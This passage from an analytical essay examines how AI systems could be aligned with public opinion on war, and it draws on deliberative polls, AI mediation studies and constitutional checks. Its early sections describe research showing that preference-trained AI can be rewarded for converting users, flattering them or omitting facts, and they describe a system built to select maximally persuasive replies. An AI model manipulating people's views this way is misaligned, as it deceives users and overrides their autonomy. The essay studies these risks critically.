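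Their main example is an imaginary man called Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. Over three rounds, the AI scores a total of +100, which is more than it could get by leaving him alone. An AI trained to maximise Bob's ratings over three or more rounds would therefore convert him. It doesn't need a goal of spreading conspiracy theories, because it only has to find the course of action that scores best.

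The obvious remedy is to specify which of Bob's preferences the AI should serve, but each choice has a cost:

| Preferences the AI serves | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Later persuasion can't change the AI's goal | People can't change the goal either, even for good reasons |
| Current, at each moment | The AI responds to what people want now | It can gain by changing what they want next |
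| Final | People judge with hindsight | It can gain from anything that makes them approve in the end |
| Those people would have had without the AI | The AI's influence doesn't count | The AI can't help people reach better views, and nobody can observe these preferences directly |

An AI that committed itself to the public's view at the time of the Iraq invasion would still have backed the war in 2008, when most Americans called it a mistake. Relying on initial preferences like this also leaves an AI with a reason to influence people. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his first wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

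An AI that serves final preferences has the most freedom to manipulate people, because it ignores their earlier objections. An AI adviser that expected citizens to judge it after a war could score well by convincing them that the war had gone well. Carroll and colleagues compare this with ordinary preference learning, in which people rate an answer after reading it. Flattery or a convenient omission can then raise the rating, just as a more useful answer can.

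Developers could also stop the AI from planning ahead. That would protect Bob, since converting him loses 100 points in the first round. But it wouldn't stop influence that is rewarded immediately, such as a misleading headline that gets a click and leaves the reader disappointed. An AI that considered the longer term might avoid the headline, because disappointed readers stop clicking.

The strictest rule that Carroll and colleagues propose lets an AI act only if every version of the person, influenced or not, would be at least as satisfied as if the AI had done nothing. The rule could allow a lesson that leaves someone better informed. Bob's two versions disagree about everything the AI could show him, so the AI must do nothing. A war adviser would often have to do nothing too, because people who have come to support a war want different things from people who still oppose it. None of the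 eight approaches that Carroll and colleagues compare avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution.

Bob and the poet are invented, and the researchers chose the numbers to make the conflict clear. The examples prove that training can reward an AI for changing people, but they don't measure how often training does this.

### A feedback loop

The danger grows if an AI consults the public repeatedly and argues for whatever the majority said last time. Suppose 52% of people support a war and 48% oppose it, and in each round the AI converts 5% of the remaining opponents. The opposition falls to 45.6% after one round and to 48% × 0.95ⁿ after *n* rounds.

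| Rounds | Support for the war, starting at 52% | Support for the war, starting at 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |

After ten rounds, a narrow majority for the war has grown to about 71%, although nobody has learned any new facts about the war. If support had started four points lower, the same AI would have produced an equally large majority against the war. That difference can come from the wording of a question, or from chance in a poll of a thousand people. Someone who saw only the last poll would find a clear public preference and no sign that the AI had helped to create it.

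The 5% figure is an assumption, but not an absurd one. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a statement supported it right after talking to an AI. If a tenth of the minority had a conversation like that in each round, the AI would convert about 5% of the minority per round. Human persuaders converted 24% to 34% of opponents, so the AI's advantage over them was smaller than the 48% suggests.

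The calculation also assumes that people stay converted, and the experiments suggest that many wouldn't. If only 40% of converts kept their new view from one round to the next, support would level off at about 56%. The 40% figure is close to the share of the effect that lasted a month in the 2025 study, though a shift in opinion fading on a scale isn't the same as people changing back. An AI that people talked to every day would have more chances to renew the effect than one they consulted once a year.

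Researchers have measured some parts of this loop. Conversations with AI change people's opinions, and developers can train an AI on the results to make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made freely available models about 2.3 points more persuasive and their claims slightly less accurate.

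The persuasion experiments didn't test the whole loop. The researchers chose the position the AI defended, and the AI didn't adopt a new goal when people's opinions changed. In the Nature study, they also assigned the chatbots' sides at random so that the experiments wouldn't shift opinion overall. The rise from 52% to 71% is therefore only a calculation. To test it, researchers would have to let an AI take its position from a group's majority and talk to the same people over several months, then compare them with a similar group that hadn't talked to the AI.

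## Which ways of consulting citizens would hold up better?

Two months before the invasion of Iraq, 343 randomly selected Americans spent a weekend in Philadelphia discussing foreign policy. Researchers polled them by telephone beforehand and again at the end. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method, called deliberative polling, in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to study an issue. In principle, these considered answers should be harder for a president or a chatbot to shift than those pollsters collect on the night of a speech.

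### A weekend on Iraq

The participants read briefing papers that set out competing arguments, talked in small groups led by trained moderators, and questioned panels of experts. *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (Brady, Fishkin and Luskin, 2003) compares the participants' final answers with those of a control group that answered at about the same time without deliberating.

| Opinion in January 2003 | Deliberators | Control group |
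|---|---|---|
| Iraq is a threat | 87% | 74% |
| Invade if inspectors find evidence of weapons that convinces both the US and the UN Security Council | 77% | 73% |
| Invade if the evidence convinces only the US | 37% | 46% |
| Invade if inspectors find nothing new but the US still has reasons to suspect weapons | 22% | 31% |

The deliberators were more worried about Iraq than the control group but less willing to invade without the UN. The Security Council was still unconvinced in March, so on these figures most people in both groups would have opposed the invasion that took place. In a newspaper poll published the same weekend, two-thirds of Americans favoured military action to disarm Iraq when asked a question that didn't mention the UN. The polls aren't strictly comparable, but spelling out the circumstances seems to have lowered support by about 20 points, and a weekend of discussion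 by another nine, so a pollster could have got much of the benefit by asking a longer question.

The control group answered only once, so some of the nine-point gap may have existed before the weekend. But the deliberators' own answers moved in the same direction. PBS NewsHour's *Shifts in Public Opinion During the Deliberative Poll* (2003) reports that their support for the United States acting alone to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction fell from 58% to 44%.

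The discussion did not obviously correct people's mistakes about Iraq. If the experts on both sides believed that Hussein had the weapons, questioning them would have spread the error. The participants did learn about other subjects. The share who knew roughly how little of the US budget goes to foreign aid rose from 19% to 64%, and support for spending more rose from 20% to 53%. But Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar acknowledge in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (2004) that only two of the knowledge questions concerned war or military security.

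They also had the impression that the approaching war made the Philadelphia discussions relatively partisan. A parallel online version, in which 280 people met for an hour twice a week from December, seemed calmer. Its participants learned less, but their changes of opinion were more closely tied to what they knew by the end. If the calm explains that closer tie, governments should hold such discussions well before a crisis.

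The organisers had a lot of control over what people heard. Two organisations that promote public discussion, the National Issues Forums and the Kettering Foundation, prepared the briefing papers, and a television news programme chose the experts. For the final session, the Bush administration picked its own spokesman and the organisers picked Jimmy Carter's former national security adviser to face him. Participants probably heard the arguments presented more fairly than most voters did that winter, but this depended on the organisers wanting to be fair.

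Another deliberative poll tested whether changes of opinion last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed 523 registered voters who met in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss five subjects, including foreign policy. An advisory committee with a range of views had checked the briefing papers. Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that most sharply divided the parties. Ten months later, their views had largely moved back, and comparison with a control group showed no clear lasting effect.

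Fishkin and colleagues reply that a government only needs to know what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That's reasonable for a decision that takes effect at once. But a war can last for years, and the government would then be relying on a judgment that even the people who made it might no longer hold.

The weekend seemed to affect how people voted. A year later, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with four in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement and note that the effect could favour the other party in another election. But a Republican president could still cite the gap as a reason to ignore such a group's advice on a war.

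### Who chooses the citizens and the question

A citizens' assembly also brings together people chosen by lot, but it usually meets for longer and writes recommendations. One on Germany's role in the world met online for 50 hours in January and February 2021, according to a Bundestag document, and produced 32 recommendations (Bürgerrat's *Patron Wolfgang Schäuble accepts proposals from Citizens' Assembly on foreign policy*, 2021). Its members wanted more emphasis on preventing conflict but also a modern, properly equipped army (Mehr Demokratie's *Foreign policy by lot*). The evaluators considered it a successful prototype (RIFS's *Top Marks for Citizens’ Assembly on Germany’s Role in the World*). But the members discussed general policy a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the assembly doesn't show how citizens would deliberate during a war.

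Governments can also avoid holding an assembly when they might not like its advice. Ireland's "triple lock" requires the approval of the government, the lower house of parliament and the UN before more than 12 soldiers can go abroad, according to a motion in the Oireachtas (2025), the Irish parliament. People Before Profit, a left-wing opposition party, accused the government in *Another Sly Move To Get Rid Of Neutrality* of promising a citizens' assembly on neutrality and then replacing it with a forum of hand-picked experts. The Irish Times reported the forum's outcome under the headline *Security report says prevailing view is triple lock should be changed* (2023), but the Government of Ireland's *Statement by Tánaiste on publication of the report of the Consultative Forum* lists the triple lock among the contested subjects.

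The party wants to keep Ireland neutral, so it had its own reasons to prefer an assembly. But drawing members by lot would have made it harder for anyone to predict or arrange the result. The assembly still wouldn't have given a voice to people outside Ireland. An assembly on a war could include people from the country under attack, but that country's government might not let them take part or speak freely.

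### An AI as mediator

Assemblies are slow and expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five.

Each group member privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predictions to choose which statements the group sees. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the AI drafts new versions that take account of the criticisms.

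Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, though the human mediators were other participants with some training, not professionals. Groups were also less divided after using the AI. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight points on average, which is like moving from a 60–40 split to 64–36. Groups that only read one another's opinions didn't become less divided. But opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

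People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, but the machine gave their views a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. Writing in private could also have helped the Athenians who were afraid to raise a hand against the Sicilian expedition. It would help less in Russia, where people would worry about who might read what they wrote.

The machine can't check facts. Tessler and colleagues ran an online assembly of 200 people representative of the British public, but left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. They acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. If five people all believed that Hussein had helped the September 11 terrorists, the machine could write a clear and fair case for war that all five would endorse, based on their mistake.

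On some questions, different groups in that assembly also moved in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to a 51% majority. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused such shifts, but other experiments give reason to keep checking.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants trusted the process more with an AI facilitator and said they felt more included, although participation was no more equal. The finding that facilitators shifted the shares comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. But a shift of that size could turn 48%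 support for war into a majority, and the people who had been steered might think the process fairer than an ordinary discussion.

A later study, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), found that an AI that guided people's reflection improved their discussions without changing opinions disproportionately. It still warns that a supposedly neutral AI could unintentionally steer the public.

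Talking to a chatbot alone may reproduce only some of the effects of deliberating with other people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policies from earlier deliberative polls with AI models that were not told to persuade them. Participants' average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. But the polls had also brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the chatbots did not. This suggests that a chatbot can supply arguments and information, but people may need to meet their opponents to move towards them. None of the discussions was about a war.

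Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest a way to include many more people. A thousand people could form 100 groups of ten. The AI could look for common ground within each group, then combine the groups' statements in stages. People could check their own group's statement, which makes the process easier to inspect than a single summary of a thousand opinions. The researchers warn that a larger system might produce bland statements. That could be dangerous in a war, because almost everyone could endorse "defend the country while seeking peace", and a president could cite it to support nearly anything.

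A system that looks for agreement can also hide a disagreement the government needs to know about. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the researcher Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups are also less willing to accept AI mediation. If they stay away, the statement will represent only the people who trust the AI.

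### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers and economists would rely on idealised preferences instead of the ones people express. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 for counting people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were thinking clearly. He also excluded preferences based on malice, envy, resentment or sadism, though a sadist's other interests would still count as much as anyone's.

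Estimates of what an informed public would want can depend heavily on who makes them, as the Iraq war shows. Few Americans who held none of the three common false beliefs about the war supported it. One designer could treat that as the informed public's view and have an AI oppose the war. Another could argue that correcting the false beliefs would have changed few minds, and have an AI support it. No poll could prove either designer wrong about what Americans really wanted.

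Excluding hostile preferences, as Harsanyi proposed, raises a similar problem. In Sagan and Valentino's experiment, many of the Americans who approved of a nuclear strike on Mashhad thought the Iranian people shared the blame for the war. Someone would have to decide whether that belief was malice or a mistaken judgment about responsibility. Others approved to save American soldiers. That motive isn't malicious, so Harsanyi's rule would still count their preferences, however many civilians the strike killed.

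In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". He distinguished ignoring some preferences before adding them up from restricting the result, for example by giving people rights. He also thought people launder their own preferences in public debate, because they have to offer reasons that others might accept. This is an argument for deliberation, since few people would stand up in an assembly and propose bombing a city out of spite. But the vote on Sicily shows that public debate can also suppress honest doubts.

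Yudkowsky's proposal for a very powerful AI, coherent extrapolated volition, takes idealisation furthest. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't predict them. This would count the people of Mashhad, whom an American poll leaves out, and a narrow majority in favour of an attack wouldn't be enough to order one.

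However, nobody could check the AI's prediction. If it predicted that a wiser humanity would favour a war that most living people opposed, they could not tell whether it had understood them better than they understood themselves or had made a mistake. Asking people whether they accept the prediction would provide a check, but their answers would depend on the ordinary preferences the method was meant to improve on.

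*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that stays closer to what people say. It would record people's considered judgments about possible futures in a large table, with a row for each person and a column for each item, such as a goal or a value. Anyone could compare the table with what people had said after deliberating. But the paper takes no firm position on how to combine the rows, and that choice can decide the outcome, as it did for the 23 voters choosing between a strike, sanctions and talks.

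### Standards for the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI should be aligned with standards that suit its role, rather than with preferences. Everyone with a stake in that role should be able to agree on the standards. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital. Nurses may emphasise caring for the whole person, while doctors may emphasise accurate diagnosis, but both professions accept principles such as respecting patients' autonomy. An AI that averaged the two groups' preferences could miss both their differences and the principles they share.

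Standards for an AI war adviser could be modeled on those of existing professions. Since 2007, written standards have required American intelligence analysts to work independently of political considerations, explain how uncertain they are and separate evidence from assumptions. An AI held to the same rules in 2003 would have had to tell Bush how weak the evidence for Iraq's weapons was, whatever the polls showed. The rules can't guarantee that the evidence is right, but they discourage the adviser from exaggerating it.

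People can also agree on such standards before they know whom the standards will help. In December 2025, most Republicans wanted Trump to get approval from Congress before attacking Venezuela, but few did after the raid. If they had accepted a standard requiring approval in December, it would still have applied in January.

Standards of this kind are more useful for judging an adviser's honesty than for choosing its goals. They could require an AI to estimate how many people an invasion would kill, but they couldn't settle how many deaths would be too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave that to agreement among the people affected. In a war, those people include the enemy's citizens, who are unlikely to agree with the attacker and may be impossible to consult. Designers would then have to imagine what everyone would accept, which again means guessing at idealised preferences.

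A role can also have bad standards. A dictator's advisers may all agree that their job is to carry out his wishes. Li warns that even a sincere attempt to consult everyone could worsen inequality, because some communities have better institutions for working out and presenting their views. Li also cites a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own. Leaving those groups out would therefore have changed the standards.

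### Rules that restrain a majority

In 427 BC, the citizens of Athens voted to kill every adult man in Mytilene, a city that had rebelled against them, and to enslave the women and children. They sent a ship with the order. The next day, many regretted it, and the assembly met again. A speaker named Diodotus argued that the killings would do Athens no good, because future rebels would have no reason to surrender. The assembly narrowly reversed its decision and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time to stop the massacre. The Athenians still executed about a thousand men they held responsible for the revolt.

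The citizens had time to calm down overnight, and a second debate gave them better arguments, though they received no important new facts. But the delay saved Mytilene only because the second crew rowed almost without a break. A rule requiring two assembly votes before any such order left the harbour would have been safer.

A second debate can also make things worse. A few days after the Athenians voted for the Sicilian expedition, Nicias spoke against it, and they responded by approving a larger force. Delay is more likely to help when new evidence is expected. In March 2003, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said his team needed months to finish its work in Iraq. A rule requiring the United States to wait would have allowed the evidence to arrive before the invasion.

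Requiring a supermajority in Congress might have stopped the more justified of two American wars against Iraq. In October 2002, Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, both more than two-thirds. In January 1991, it authorised the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by only 250 to 183 and 52 to 47. A two-thirds rule would therefore have blocked the war that reversed an actual invasion and allowed the one based on claims about weapons that didn't exist. A supermajority rule works best when politicians make their mistakes independently, but they often rely on the same intelligence.

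Rights can protect people who have no vote, which higher thresholds and second debates can't do directly. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley gives a peacetime example. If a town that is 80% Catholic votes on everything anyone builds, its Muslim minority may never get a mosque. The laws of war similarly protect foreigners by forbidding deliberate attacks on civilians. That rule would forbid the nuclear strike on Mashhad whether 10% or 60% of Americans approved. But the government planning the attack often has to enforce the rule against itself, and its lawyers can describe the city as a military target.

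The War Powers Resolution shows that a rule can fail even when its purpose is clear. Congress passed it in 1973, over President Richard Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from starting wars alone. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and end their involvement after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely.

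Presidents have found ways around the 60-day limit. In 1999, the United States took part in NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia without specific authorisation from Congress. In 2011, Barack Obama's administration argued that its part in the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities", so the limit did not apply. When a war stops and restarts, as the Iran War did, a president can argue that each round of fighting starts a new 60-day count.

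Congress gave itself the power to order troops home without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision about a different law cast doubt on that power. Congress now generally needs a resolution that the president can veto. Trump vetoed such resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president can continue a war with the support of just 34 senators.

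A better rule would stop a war automatically, perhaps by cutting off the money, unless the legislature voted to continue it. An expiry date also makes politicians reconsider a decision after they know more. The authorisation that Congress passed three days after September 11 has no expiry date, and presidents of both parties have used it against groups that did not exist in 2001. But renewal could become routine, and an enemy who knew the date might wait for it.

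Every extra approval also gives someone the power to block a justified action. In the Oireachtas (2025) record, Irish ministers object that the triple lock lets the permanent members of the Security Council, who include Russia and China, veto decisions about Irish troops. Someone who distrusts the Irish government may accept this, but someone who wants Ireland to help a country Russia has attacked probably won't.

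### Command, veto, advice or the choice of leaders

In the 1930s, Louis Ludlow, a congressman from Indiana, proposed a constitutional amendment that would have required a national referendum before a declaration of war took effect, except after an invasion or attack. In polls, around seven in ten Americans supported the idea. President Roosevelt warned that it would cripple any president's conduct of foreign relations, and in January 1938 the House voted 209 to 188 against bringing it to the floor.

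As Ludlow wrote it, the amendment would have made little difference since the Second World War. The United States last declared war in 1942, and has since fought in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Iran without a declaration. If the amendment had covered every planned attack, the polls suggest that voters would have approved the invasion of Iraq and rejected the attack on Iran. A campaign before either referendum could have changed the result.

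A veto can also stop a country from joining a war that its citizens later think was right. In the first half of 1941, about eight in ten Americans told Gallup they would vote to stay out of the war against Germany and Italy. By early 1944, few expected to regret entering it.

A veto is easier for citizens to use than a command, because they only have to accept or reject a definite plan. If public opinion were a command, the government would have to do whatever the majority asked, but polls rarely provide instructions clear enough to follow. In November 2026, one survey found a majority for ending the conflict with Iran and another found a majority for expanding limited strikes.

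If public opinion is only advisory, leaders can ignore bad polls but also good ones, as Trump did before attacking Iran. The German assembly likewise could not make the government adopt its recommendations.

Citizens can also choose the people who decide. They then don't need to judge intelligence about a foreign laboratory, and they can punish leaders who misled them. But elections combine many issues and come late, after a war has already killed people. Voters re-elected Bush in 2004, after inspectors had failed to find the weapons, and Trump's party lost Congress eight months after the attack on Iran. We can't tell from either result what voters would have decided about the war alone.

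The table compares the remedies. "In theory" means a remedy would work only if someone could carry it out correctly, and "new risk" means it gives someone another way to manipulate the result.

| Remedy | Wording | Leaders' influence | People left out | Fear | Correlated error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative polls and assemblies | Partly | Partly | Only if invited | No | If the briefing corrects it | Partly, but organisers have influence |
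| AI mediation | Partly, since people write their own answers | No | No | Partly, if answers stay private | No | New risk |
| Idealised preferences | In theory | In theory | Only if counted | In theory | In theory | New risk |
| Standards for a role | Yes, once agreed | Partly | Only if they help write them | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Rights a majority can't override | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Yes, if enforced | Partly, if they protect dissent | Limit the harm | Limit the harm |
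| Supermajorities | Partly | No, if leaders agree | No | No | No | Partly |
| Delay and a second vote | Partly | Partly | No | No | If new evidence arrives | Partly, if persuasion fades |
| Authorisation by a legislature, with an expiry date | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly, at renewal | Partly |
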